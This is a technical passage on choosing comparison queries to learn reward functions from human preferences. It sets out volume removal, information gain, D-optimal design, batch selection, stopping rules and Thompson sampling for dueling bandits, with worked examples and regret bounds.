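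The shortcut changes the posterior only slightly. After the first answer to C, the probability of (1, 0) is 0.70 instead of 0.75, and for B the two functions give the same posterior. But the theorem no longer holds when the shortcut is used to score queries. When the options are identical, as in A, f equals 1 for both answers, so neither answer removes anything and A scores zero, the lowest possible score. Under the smaller-of-two-removals rule, B scores 0.47 and C scores 0.29, which is a sensible order.

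Sadigh uses one symbol for both functions, so it is unclear which one the optimiser used to score queries. If it used the logistic, the theorem applies in full. If it used the shortcut, identical options could never have won, but the thesis's performance guarantee would not cover the method, because its proof assumes the logistic. The shortcut's values for the two answers also add up to more than 1, so they are not probabilities, and 2p(1 − p) no longer gives the expected removal. Switching functions has little effect on the posterior but can move A from first place to last, which is a good reason to distrust unnormalised volume as a measure of learning.

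### With a Gaussian posterior

If the posterior is Gaussian, w·z has mean m and variance s². When m = 0, w·z is symmetric about zero, so p = 1/2 because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. The score is therefore 0.5 for any s². A query with s² = 100, where the plausible weights disagree strongly about the answer, gets the same score as one with s² = 0.01, where they all predict a probability close to 1/2.

Before the first answer, every query divides the prior equally. The usual priors, the uniform ball and the Gaussian centred on zero, are both symmetric about the origin, and each query corresponds to a plane through the origin. Volume removal therefore has no basis for choosing the first query.

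When m ≠ 0, the variance has some effect on the score. With m = 1, the score is 0.39 if s² = 0, about 0.45 if s² = 4 and about 0.48 if s² = 16. But the learner can also raise the score by making the options more alike. Halving z halves m and divides s² by four, which brings p closer to 1/2 for any Gaussian with m ≠ 0. For the query with m = 1 and s² = 4, halving z raises the score from 0.45 to 0.48, the same gain as from quadrupling the variance, but the person's answer then gives less information about w.

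Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the person's favourite. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, and so does a choice between 2 and 8, but the second is far easier to answer because hardly anyone could tell 4.9 from 5.1. One fix would be to ask the query with the largest s² among those with m near zero. Bıyık and colleagues instead propose information gain, which builds a similar preference into the score itself.

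### Why the rule worked anyway

Volume removal had performed well in several studies before anyone reported this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues attribute that success to the difficulty of the optimisation, because a search that generates its own queries often stops at a local optimum that is more informative than the global one.

Ties for the top score probably helped as well. The condition p = 1/2 is a single equation in the d entries of z, so the feature differences with the top score form a surface, which for a Gaussian posterior is the plane m = 0. Identical options are only one point on that surface, so a search that starts from two clearly different trajectories will usually reach the surface at another point and stop there. But every point on the surface has the same score, so the query found may not be a good one. Local search was also slow in five simulated tasks, where Bıyık and Sadigh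 measured 79 to 189 seconds per query, against less than six for batches chosen from a pool. They also report signs that poor local optima limited its performance.

Pools offer a different protection because they may contain no identical pairs. An exact match is very unlikely among 500,000 pairs of randomly generated trajectories. The driving pool in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* contains only trajectories that are optimal for some plausible reward, so the two options in a pair tend to differ in ways that matter to some driver.

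A single identical pair could ruin the procedure, because the rule would choose it at every step and the answers would give no information. The pair's p is exactly 0.5 for any set of samples, whereas the sampled p of a good query is only close to 0.5. Pools of language-model responses need checking for identical pairs, because a model can produce the same response to a prompt twice. Exact duplicates are easy to delete, but near-duplicates also have a p close to 0.5, and participants in later user studies could not tell some of the rule's pairs apart.

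Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". In the version that Bıyık and colleagues tested, a person picks an option whose reward is higher by g with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − g)), where δ is the smallest difference they can perceive. They answer "about equal" with the probability left over after both options are counted. With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a person shown two identical options picks each with probability 0.27 and answers "about equal" with probability 0.46. This query scores 0.642, below the maximum of 0.667 for three answers, so it is no longer guaranteed to rank first.

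The improvement is fragile. Under the same model, C scores 0.644 and B 0.590, so the query that separates the two candidates best now comes last, behind one that cannot separate them at all. If δ is ln 2 (about 0.69), identical options give each answer a probability of one third and are again a global optimum.

### What the greedy guarantee covers

The proof that greedy volume removal comes close to the best adaptive plan relies on diminishing returns, a property called adaptive submodularity. For a given query, let a and b be the volumes that would remain after each of the two possible answers. The expected removal is 2ab/(a + b), which increases with both a and b. Every earlier answer multiplies the density by numbers no greater than 1, so a and b cannot grow as answers accumulate, and neither can the query's expected removal.

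Therefore, if the best plan of k questions removes a volume V in expectation, some available question always closes at least 1/k of the gap between V and the volume removed so far, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After l questions, the remaining gap is at most V(1 − 1/k)^l ≤ V·e^(−l/k). The greedy learner thus removes at least 63% of V after k questions, and setting l = k ln(1/ε) gives Sadigh's bound.

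For batches of b queries, Bıyık and Sadigh prove a weaker guarantee that multiplies the number of questions by b. Two of their batch methods always keep the single best query, and the proof assumes that the other queries in the batch remove no volume. With batches of ten, the guarantee for 95% takes thirty times as many questions as the best plan, rather than three times, although this is a worst case.

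Both results compare the learner with the best plan available, which may be poor. Sadigh notes that the trajectories a car can drive might not allow any query that removes much volume.

A larger problem with identical options is that asking about them repeatedly is a best adaptive plan by this measure, even though it teaches the learner nothing. After k questions with two answers each, there are 2^k possible sequences of answers. The volume left after a sequence equals its predicted probability, so the expected volume left is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 1/2^k. Asking about the same identical pair k times achieves this minimum. Ten such questions remove 99.9% of the volume but leave the posterior unchanged. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which restates the identical-options theorem, acknowledges that the guarantee "does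 not say much about the learning performance", because it concerns the distribution before rescaling.

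## Information gain

Information gain picks the query whose answer is expected to leave the least uncertainty about w, measured by the entropy of the posterior. It measures the posterior after Bayes' rule rescales it, whereas volume removal goes wrong by measuring it before. For a short list of candidate weights, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over their probabilities. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that shifts their probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05 reduces it to 0.29 bits. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging experiments this way in 1956. Machine-learning researchers often call the rule BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

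### Two ways to write the score

By definition, the score is the current entropy of w minus its expected entropy after the answer y:

gain = H(w) − E_y[H(w | y)]

This form is awkward to compute. With 7,000 candidate queries and two possible answers to each, the learner would have to work out 14,000 updated posteriors, and the entropy of a distribution over many weights is hard to estimate from samples. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by rearranging the formula. The gain is the average, over w and y, of log p(w | y)/p(w). Bayes' rule makes that ratio equal to p(y | w)/p(y), so the same average can be written with entropies of the answer:

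gain = h(p) − E_w[h(σ(w·z))]

Here p is the average predicted probability of the first answer, as before, and h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with that probability. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew w, which comes from the person's own inconsistency. Both terms need only the current posterior. With M samples, the score is

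gain ≈ h(p) − (h(σ(w₁·z)) + … + h(σ(w_M·z))) / M

The dot products are the same ones that volume removal uses, so the two rules cost about the same to run. For queries A, B and C from the previous section, the score in bits works out as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predicted answer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| Average entropy of the answer given w | 1.000 | 0.286 | 0.675 |
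| Information gain | 0 | 0.714 | 0.296 |
| Expected entropy of w after the answer | 1.000 | 0.286 | 0.704 |

The starting entropy of w is 1 bit, so by definition the last two rows add up to 1. A query with identical options, which volume removal ranked first, now has the lowest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues point out that this holds for any posterior, because the answer has the same distribution under every w.

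Adding the "about equal" option, which caused problems for volume removal, also leaves the ranking unchanged. With δ = 1, A still scores 0, while B scores 0.76 and C about 0.35.

### Questions the person can answer

The second term penalises queries on which the person would hesitate. Queries A and B have the same first term, but B scores higher because either passenger would answer it with 95% reliability. A query scores high only if plausible weights disagree about the answer and each predicts its own answer confidently.

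Dropping the second term gives maximum entropy sampling, which ranks pairs exactly as volume removal does. Houlsby and colleagues compared maximum entropy sampling with information gain on classification problems. It did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the class boundary, because it could not distinguish label noise from uncertainty about the model. On many real datasets it did as well as information gain, which they take as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. Human preferences are usually noisier, especially between options of similar quality.

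In a user study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people answered questions about simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 people answered questions about a real robot arm. On all three tasks, participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as significantly easier than those chosen by volume removal.

A question counts as easy in this model, though, if the two options differ widely in reward, however long the person must watch or read to notice. A comparison in which six features change at once may be tiring even when w·z is large. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person, and they suggest adding an extra term to the objective that favours queries in which one feature differs much more than the rest.

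### With a Gaussian posterior

With a Gaussian posterior, both terms of the score are averages over w·z alone, which has mean m and variance s²:

gain = h(∫ σ(x) N(x; m, s²) dx) − ∫ h(σ(x)) N(x; m, s²) dx

Scoring a candidate therefore requires only one-dimensional integrals, whatever the dimension of w. The learner can also tabulate the score once over a grid of m and s² and look up values afterwards.

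At m = 0, where volume removal gives every query the same score, the information gain rises from 0.002 bits at s² = 0.01 to 0.81 bits at s² = 100. For a query with m = 1 and s² = 4, making the options more alike by halving z raised the volume removal score, but it cuts the information gain from 0.31 to 0.13 bits.

Houlsby and colleagues found a formula that needs no integration. It replaces the logistic curve with the probit choice model, in which the person picks the first option with probability Φ(w·z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Under this model the first term is exact, because averaging Φ over a Gaussian gives another Φ. For the second, they replace the entropy curve h(Φ(x)) with the bell curve exp(−x²/(π ln 2)), which is never more than 0.003 away from it. The result is

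gain ≈ h(Φ(m/√(s² + 1))) − C/√(s² + C²) × exp(−m²/(2(s² + C²)))

where C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. A learner that uses the logistic model can still apply the formula by first dividing m by 1.70 and s² by 2.90, since σ(x) is close to Φ(x/1.70). Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, use the same formula to choose pairwise comparisons for many users at once.

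The Gaussian posterior can introduce a much larger error than this formula does. Houlsby and colleagues used the approximate score to choose a query from a cancer dataset, then measured how much of the best available gain they had lost. The formula's bell curve accounted for a loss of about 0.2%. The loss from the Gaussian posterior was about 41% with a Laplace approximation, which matches the posterior's peak and curvature, and about 7% with expectation propagation, which matches its mean and variance. Their model was a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, so these figures may not carry over to a linear reward with a few features.

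Matching moments also takes little computation for a linear reward. Sauré and Vielma, in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, show that, starting from a Gaussian, one answer changes the distribution of w only through w·z. The learner can therefore find the new mean and variance of w·z by one-dimensional integration, then use C to update the other weights. In the earlier one-weight case, this gives the exact mean and variance, unlike the Laplace approximation.

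### D-optimal design as a local version

When s² is small, the score has a simple form. Let p = σ(m). The slope of σ at m is p(1 − p), so if w·z varies with variance s², the probability of the first answer varies with variance of about p²(1 − p)²s². The entropy of an average exceeds the average entropy by roughly half this variance times the curvature of h, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) in natural units. Multiplying these together gives

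gain ≈ p(1 − p)s²/2 nats

One nat is about 1.44 bits.

D-optimal design leads to the same expression from another direction. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the log of the determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. A new answer adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the precision matrix Λ, and the determinant then grows by a simple factor:

det(Λ + p(1 − p)zzᵀ) = det(Λ) × (1 + p(1 − p)s²)

The entropy therefore falls by ½ ln(1 + p(1 − p)s²) nats. For small x, ln(1 + x) is approximately x, so this reduction matches the information gain to first order. Greedy D-optimal design, which picks the query with the largest determinant, is therefore a local version of information gain.

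In *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) derive the log-determinant score for the whole family of models that includes logistic regression. In these models, an answer adds the same curvature whichever option the person chooses, so the learner need not average over the two possible answers. If the answers were numbers with Gaussian noise instead of choices, the two rules would agree exactly, as the documentation for the design software *cvxoptdes* (2026) shows for Bayesian linear regression.

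With yes-or-no answers they separate as s² grows. The table gives the scores in bits at m = 0:

| s² | Exact gain | Closed form of Houlsby and colleagues | Log-determinant | First-order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 2.89 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 2.35 | 18.0 |

A choice between two options can provide at most one bit, but the log-determinant exceeds one bit well before s² = 16. It treats the answer as a numerical measurement of w·z with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)), and the information from such a measurement has no upper limit. The inflated scores don't change the ranking of queries with m = 0, because every column rises with s².

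The ranking can change when m differs between queries. A query with m = 0 and s² = 4 has a log-determinant score of 0.50 bits, and one with m = 3 and s² = 16 has 0.39, so D-optimal design chooses the query with m = 0. The exact gains are 0.33 and 0.47 bits, so the query with m = 3 is more informative. D-optimal design underrates this query because it evaluates p(1 − p) at the mean, where the person is 95% likely to choose the first option. But about 23% of the plausible weights give the second option a higher reward, so the answer is much less predictable than it would be at the mean.

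Any design rule based on this matrix needs an estimate of p, because p depends on the unknown w. *Reviving The Classics* uses the current best model's prediction. Its basic score counts only the new queries, while a "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier answers, as the formula above does. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) avoids estimating p by using a matrix that does not involve the unknown parameters. This makes the design robust to a bad estimate of w, but the rule can no longer distinguish queries with uncertain answers from those with obvious ones.

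Sauré and Vielma give a formula that uses a one-dimensional integral to average the log-determinant over the whole posterior. But in their simulations, a version that used the posterior mean instead performed almost as well as their main method, so the difference may matter little when the prior is reasonable and there are few features.

Sauré and Vielma's work comes from conjoint analysis, the branch of market research that infers how much consumers value each product attribute from their choices between products. Researchers had long followed two rules of thumb: choose products that the consumer finds about equally attractive, and cut the region of plausible weights across its longest axis. The first keeps m near zero, and the second makes s² large for a given length of z. Sauré and Vielma show exactly how the two trade off in the expected determinant. In their example, two cuts pass through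 the centre of an ellipse, and the cut across the longest axis leaves a posterior region about 20% smaller than the cut across the shortest.

### Choosing several queries at once

A batch of the ten highest-scoring queries tends to contain many near-copies, because adding separate scores counts information the queries share more than once.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. They put three slightly different copies of each image in the pool and selected images ten at a time. Taking the ten images with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random. They avoided the problem by scoring each batch as a whole, by how much information its labels together provide about the parameters. On the ordinary digit dataset, selecting by this joint score reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with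 250 for individual scores.

For a Gaussian posterior, the determinant provides a joint score. Define k_ij = √(a_i a_j) z_iᵀCz_j, where a_i is p(1 − p) for query i. Two queries multiply the determinant of the precision matrix by

(1 + k₁₁)(1 + k₂₂) − k₁₂²

The subtracted term grows with the overlap between the queries and is zero when they concern unrelated combinations of weights. Suppose there are two weights with prior variance 4, and the pool contains two copies of z = (1, 0) and one query with z = (0, 0.9). Scored separately, each copy gets 0.50 bits and the other query gets 0.43, so the two copies rank highest. Scored jointly, the two copies have a factor of 3 and get 0.79 bits, while a copy and the other query have a factor of 3.62 and get 0.93 bits, so the mixed pair is more informative. Two copies are probably even worse than this in practice, because the model treats repeated answers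 as independent, but a person may just remember what they said.

The learner can build such a batch greedily. After choosing each query, it adds that query's term to the precision matrix without waiting for the answer, since the term does not depend on it. In the example, s² for the remaining copy falls from 4 to 2 and its score from 0.50 to 0.29, so the learner chooses the other query next. A score that takes less computation is the sum of p(1 − p)s²/2 over the batch. Kirsch and Gal show that this sum is an upper bound on the log-determinant score, but it does not account for overlap between queries, so a learner using it selects the duplicates again.

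Without the Gaussian approximation, the joint score takes much more computation, because the learner has to consider every combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no queries have 1,024 combinations, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. With the approximation, scoring a batch of fifty needs only the log-determinant of a 50 × 50 matrix. Kirsch and colleagues, whose digit labels have ten possible values, enumerated the combinations for roughly the first four items and sampled them after that. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) also lists the exponential memory use of considering every combination as a limitation.

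### What greedy selection guarantees

Choosing a batch greedily by joint information achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the highest joint information possible for a batch of that size. The proof uses submodularity, which means that a query never adds more information to a batch after other queries have been added. The proof requires the answers to be independent given w, so it fails if people get tired or try to be consistent with their earlier answers.

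Bıyık and colleagues extend the guarantee to queries asked one after another. Assuming a finite set of queries and no sampling error, they state the bound Sadigh proved for volume removal, with information gained in place of volume removed. Because this bound concerns the rescaled posterior, a query with identical options provides no information.

The cited theorem covers only sets of queries chosen before any answers arrive. Diminishing returns can fail when the learner uses earlier answers to choose later queries, as repeating query B shows. The first answer has an expected gain of 0.71 bits and leaves the two candidates with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Asking B again then has an expected gain of only 0.17 bits. But if the second answer contradicts the first, both candidates return to 0.5, and asking B a third time again has an expected gain of 0.71 bits. The proof for volume removal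 covers adaptive choices because the unnormalised volume can never increase. The argument for information gain therefore supports greedy batches but leaves the adaptive case unproved.

### When to stop asking

Information gain has a unit, so the learner can compare it with the cost of a question. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c from each query's gain, choose the query with the largest difference, and stop when that difference is negative. The cost can represent the person's time or how hard the options are to interpret. If c is 0.2 bits for every question, a learner that can only ask B asks it once and stops.

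The stopping rule is to ask no more questions once the best one's expected information gain is less than its cost. The argument that this is optimal uses submodularity, which means that a question asked later is expected to add no more information than it would if asked now. If no question is worth its cost now, each additional question therefore increases the expected loss.

This proof also compares stopping only with lists of questions fixed in advance, and a plan that reacts to the answers can do better. Suppose the learner has asked B once and each further question carries a penalty of 0.17 bits. The expected gain from asking again is 0.167 bits, so the rule stops. But there is a 9.5% chance that a second answer would contradict the first, and a third question would then have an expected net gain of 0.54 bits. Asking the second question, and the third only after a contradiction, has an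 expected net gain of about 0.05 bits. The rule can therefore stop slightly too early, although the loss in this example is small.

In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues tuned the cost on 100 artificial users and tested the rule on 100 others. The rule stopped the queries close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest. With real users, someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, because the theory doesn't determine that value.

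### Few samples in many dimensions

A modest number of samples is enough to estimate the gain of a query fixed in advance. With m = 0, s² = 4 and 100 independent samples, the standard error is about 0.03 bits. Searching for the best query makes the error much larger, because the search tends to pick queries whose estimated gains happen to be too high.

The extreme case is a learner that composes its own queries and has fewer samples than weights. Suppose the posterior over 4,096 weights is a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same variance in every direction, and the learner has 100 samples from it. It can then find a z for which w·z is 5 for half the samples and −5 for the other half, which gives an estimated gain of 0.94 bits. Over the full posterior, however, w·z has a variance of only about 0.6, and the true gain is about 0.09 bits. Choosing from a fixed pool limits the problem, and rescoring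 the highest-scoring candidates with fresh samples would expose the worst overestimates.

Ensembles provide even fewer samples. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared information gain with a simpler score based on votes. If a fraction f of the models rank the first option higher, the score is f(1 − f). Using this score with an ensemble gave the best results overall. The score discards each model's confidence, so B and C would tie, but it avoids the error that makes volume removal fail, because models that all rate two options the same do not count as disagreeing. Discarding confidence may do little harm when the ensemble has only a few neural networks, since their confidence is often unreliable.

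### A person noisier than the model assumes

Information gain relies on the choice model both to decide which questions are easy and to interpret the answers. Suppose people choose their preferred option in B only 75% of the time instead of 95%. The calculated gain is still 0.71 bits, but the actual gain is 0.19. The learner then assigns 95% probability to a candidate that should get 75%, and a stopping rule may end the questions before the error becomes apparent. One remedy is to treat the person's consistency as another unknown and average over it. Bıyık and colleagues do this in an extension of their method.

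Wrong features cause a similar problem. In the abstract of *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, an early treatment of these rules, MacKay (1992) warns that they all assume the hypothesis space is correct, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness". If no w reproduces the person's reward, the score still measures how quickly the posterior narrows, even though it narrows around a wrong answer.

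### Information that changes no decision

Even a perfectly modelled answer can be useless in practice. Suppose the passenger's weights are either (2, −3) or (2, −9), and the car only ever has to choose between overtaking and staying behind, with z = (0.3, 0.5). Both candidates favour staying behind. A query with z = (3, 1) would gain 0.72 bits and nearly settle which candidate is right, but the car would stay behind whatever the answer.

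Once the direction of w is fairly certain, information gain may also use questions to measure the length of w, which reflects the person's consistency and not their tastes. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of the score that counts only information about chosen parameters. To count only information about direction, the learner would group the samples by direction and average the predicted probabilities over length within each group before computing the second term. Uncertainty about length then counts as noise in the answer and does not raise the score.

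Houlsby and colleagues present the fact that the rule ignores decisions as an advantage when the model's use is unknown or it has several uses. If the relevant comparisons are known, a query can instead be scored by how much its answer reduces uncertainty about those comparisons rather than about w. Kirsch and Gal analyse this variant, called expected predictive information gain, and derive an approximation from the same matrices. In the driving example, it would score the query with z = (3, 1) only by how much the answer improves the prediction of whether the passenger would choose to overtake. Improving that prediction is not the same as improving the car's decision, because a better estimate of how often the passenger chooses to stay behind leaves the preferred option unchanged.

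## Thompson sampling and rules that aim at good behaviour

A learner that only has to act well can concentrate on finding the best option and leave the rest of w vague. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does this by acting on random draws from the posterior. With comparisons, each round has four steps:

1. Draw two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, independently from the posterior.
2. Find the option with the highest reward under w₁ and the option with the highest reward under w₂.
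3. Ask the person which of the two is better.
4. Update the posterior with the answer and return to step 1.

Each draw picks an option with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best one, so queries are varied when the posterior is wide and return to the same few options as it narrows. The posterior can be the Gaussian from the Laplace approximation or a stored set of samples. Step 2 takes one dot product per option for each draw, so two draws over 1,000 options need 2,000 dot products, while a rule that scores pairs has 499,500 pairs to consider. When the options are responses a language model has already written, step 2 only has to pick the one with the highest score. For a robot, step 2 is a planning problem and may be slow.

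### A case with three options

Suppose the car can overtake the other car, stay behind it, or drive slowly far behind it. The learner assigns equal probability to three possible passengers: the cautious and bold ones from before, and a balanced one with w = (3, −3). The real passenger is the cautious one.

| Option | Features | Reward, cautious (2, −3) | Reward, balanced (3, −3) | Reward, bold (3, −1) |
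|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | (0.9, 0.6) | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Stay behind | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Crawl | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Crawling is not the best option under any of the three, so Thompson sampling never shows it. In the first round, the two draws disagree about the best option with probability 4/9, in which case the learner asks for a comparison between overtaking and staying behind. Otherwise both draws pick the same option and the learner learns nothing from the round.

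Suppose the learner has asked the useful question ten times and the passenger has chosen to stay behind seven times. The posterior gives 48% to the cautious weights, 45% to the balanced ones and 8% to the bold ones. The probability that staying behind is best is now 92%, and the chance that the next two draws disagree about the best action has fallen from 44% to 14%. Each useful answer tends to shrink the bold weights' probability by a constant factor, so the number of useful comparisons grows only roughly logarithmically with the number of rounds.

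The learner can still hardly tell the cautious passenger from the balanced one, because both would stay behind. Of the other two options, the cautious passenger prefers crawling and the balanced one prefers overtaking. If staying behind later becomes impossible, the learner has to guess which of these the passenger would prefer.

Redrawing w₂ until the options differ avoids the empty rounds but doesn't fix this. Every question then compares overtaking with staying behind, and the answers give, on average, about 20 times as much evidence against the bold weights as against the balanced ones. Comparing overtaking with crawling would separate the cautious and balanced weights about eight times faster.

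With many features, the same thing happens to whole directions of w. If every strong driving option keeps to its lane, comparing them reveals almost nothing about the weight on lane-keeping.

### What regret counts

Researchers judge Thompson sampling by its regret, the reward lost by showing options other than the best one. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) sets out two common versions for a single comparison. Average regret is the reward of the best option minus the mean reward of the two options shown, and weak regret is the reward of the best option minus that of the better one shown. Total regret is the sum over all rounds. For the cautious passenger, comparing overtaking with staying behind has an average regret of 0.45 and a weak regret of 0. Comparing overtaking with crawling has an average regret of 0.8 and a weak regret of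 0.7. Showing "stay behind" twice has zero regret of both kinds, but the answer gives no information about the passenger's preferences.

Regret is a sensible measure when the person has to live through both options. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that trying out behaviour is as burdensome as asking about it, as it might be with a robot working beside someone. They contrast this with active learning that aims only at an accurate model. If the options are video clips or paragraphs, a poor one is no more of a burden to the person than a good one of the same length.

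In that case, Thompson sampling can be slow to find even the best option. After the ten answers above, comparing overtaking with crawling would provide 0.049 bits about w, while comparing overtaking with staying behind would provide 0.020. The first comparison would also provide more information about which option is best, 0.023 bits against 0.017, because the bold passenger is much keener than the others to overtake rather than crawl. Thompson sampling never selects this comparison, because the cautious and balanced passengers would both rather stay behind than do either.

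When rewards vary widely, however, there is a good reason to compare strong options with each other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* that a learner gains little from comparing a very good option with a very bad one once it knows which is better. If the reward gap is 10, the person picks the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons, and an estimate that puts the gap at 8 predicts nearly the same answers. Two near-optimal options have a small gap, so p is near 1/2 and p(1 − p) is close to its maximum.

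### From separate options to linear weights

The first guarantees for Thompson sampling with comparisons were for options without features. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, keep a separate distribution for each pair of K options over the probability that one beats the other. Their algorithm draws a full table of winning probabilities from these distributions and picks the option that beats the most others. It then draws again to choose the opponent most likely to beat that option.

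Wu and Liu also have to stop the learner from getting stuck. A good learner ends up comparing the winner with itself, which is harmless, but it can also spend a long time comparing a poor option with itself, and the learner gains no information from this. In another case they describe, one option beats each of the others 50.1% of the time, while a second beats all the rest with certainty and can look like the overall winner for many rounds. The algorithm therefore uses confidence bounds to rule out options that are unlikely to be the overall winner and opponents that have already clearly beaten the chosen option.

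An option's score is the share of the other options that it beats more than half the time. The regret in each round is the highest score minus the mean score of the two options shown. Wu and Liu prove that the total regret after T rounds with K options is O(K² log T), provided that no pair is exactly evenly matched. They improve this bound to O(K log T + K² log log T) if one option beats all the others, and in most practical cases where none does.

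These results don't assume a reward function, linear or otherwise, so they hold even when the features are insufficient. But an answer about one pair gives no information about any other pair. With a hundred options, the learner has to estimate 4,950 separate probabilities, and it starts with no data on a newly written response.

Novoseller and colleagues brought the two-draw idea to reinforcement learning, where the learner must also learn how its actions change the world. They represent a trajectory by how often it visits each combination of state and action, and each combination has its own weight. Their algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, draws a model of the world and a set of weights, computes the best policy for them, and then repeats both steps with fresh draws. The person compares one trajectory from each policy.

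For S states and A actions, total regret after T actions grows at a rate of S√(2AT log A). Regret is the expected reward of the optimal policy minus that of each policy used, summed over both and averaged over the prior. The result is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for the first hundred questions, and it holds only with high probability.

The proof assumes that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. The linear model is then correct, because visit counts can represent any reward that depends only on the current state and action. But the model needs one weight for each combination of state and action, so the number of weights grows quickly. The experiment with a car climbing a hill divides position and velocity into ten levels each and has three actions, which makes 300 weights. The proof also replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, so that the probability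 of choosing the first option is ½ + w·z. In simulations that included logistic answers, the method did well on all three tasks and performed nearly as well as a version that received the numerical rewards.

### A guarantee for the logistic model

Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, prove a regret bound for the linear reward and logistic choices used with reward heads. "Contextual" means that the prompt and the available options can change every round. The proof needs a modified posterior because ordinary Thompson sampling can have more regret than necessary, even when rewards are linear. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) explains that this can happen when the posterior mostly underestimates an untried option. The learner then rarely draws weights that favour that option, so it rarely corrects the mistake.

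The remedy comes from *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which gives extra probability to weights that promise a high reward. In the version for comparisons, the log posterior for each draw is, up to a constant,

log p₀(w) + η Σ log p(answer | w) + μ Σ [max_a w·φ(a) − w·φ(opponent)]

Here p₀ is the prior, both sums run over past rounds, and the opponent is the option that the other draw chose. The number μ sets the strength of the optimism, and μ = 0 with η = 1 gives ordinary Thompson sampling. Subtracting the opponent's reward suits the data, since answers depend only on differences in reward, and it helps the proof because the two draws are independent given the history. The maximum makes the log posterior non-concave in general, so the learner cannot rely on a single peak and has to draw samples with a random walk. Li and colleagues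 use Langevin sampling, which follows the slope of the log posterior with added noise.

They show that expected total average regret is Õ(d√T), where the tilde hides logarithms, and that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic and constant factors. Regret per round shrinks in proportion to d/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The theorem assumes that some w reproduces the person's reward exactly. If none does, the theorem does not guarantee anything about which option the learner settles on.

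Even with the right features, the bound is too loose to predict how many labels a learner needs. For 4,096 features, d√T is larger than T until T reaches 16.8 million. The full bound also has a factor of 10e^B, where B is the largest allowed length of w if the features have length at most 1. In Li and colleagues' smallest experiment, with five features and 2,500 rounds, the bound exceeds 220,000 with a uniform prior. Choosing the worst options in every round would give a total regret of at most about 11,200.

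Later papers tackle the dependence on B. Ben Yahmed and colleagues restate the 2024 bound with a factor κ of roughly e^(2B), which exceeds 22,000 when B = 5. Li and colleagues' theorem has only the square root of this, about 148, but either factor grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues replace it in the main term with √B, using a different rule that takes the option with the highest estimated reward and then searches a set of plausible reward functions for a strong but uncertain rival. Their bound is

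Õ(d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)²)

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. The exponential factor has moved to a term that grows at most logarithmically with T. With d = 5 and B = 5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that term is still the larger one until about 7 × 10²⁰ rounds.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. With 5, 10 or 15 features and 32 options, Li and colleagues' sampler had much lower regret than several methods that add a bonus for uncertainty. It also performed well with μ = 0, a result Li and colleagues leave to future work to explain. The optimism that the proof depends on may therefore matter little in ordinary problems, where the simple two-draw rule is easier to run. However, the test problems were artificial, with exactly linear rewards, and the experiments did not compare the sampler with information gain.

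### A test on language-model responses

Cercola and colleagues apply a variant of the two-draw rule to language models. Their learner draws reward-head weights from the last-layer Laplace posterior and picks the response with the highest reward under those weights. It then chooses a rival in one of two ways. In "sparring" mode, it picks the rival at random, favouring responses with a high predicted chance of winning. In "maximum-variance" mode, it picks the response whose chance of losing to the first pick is most uncertain.

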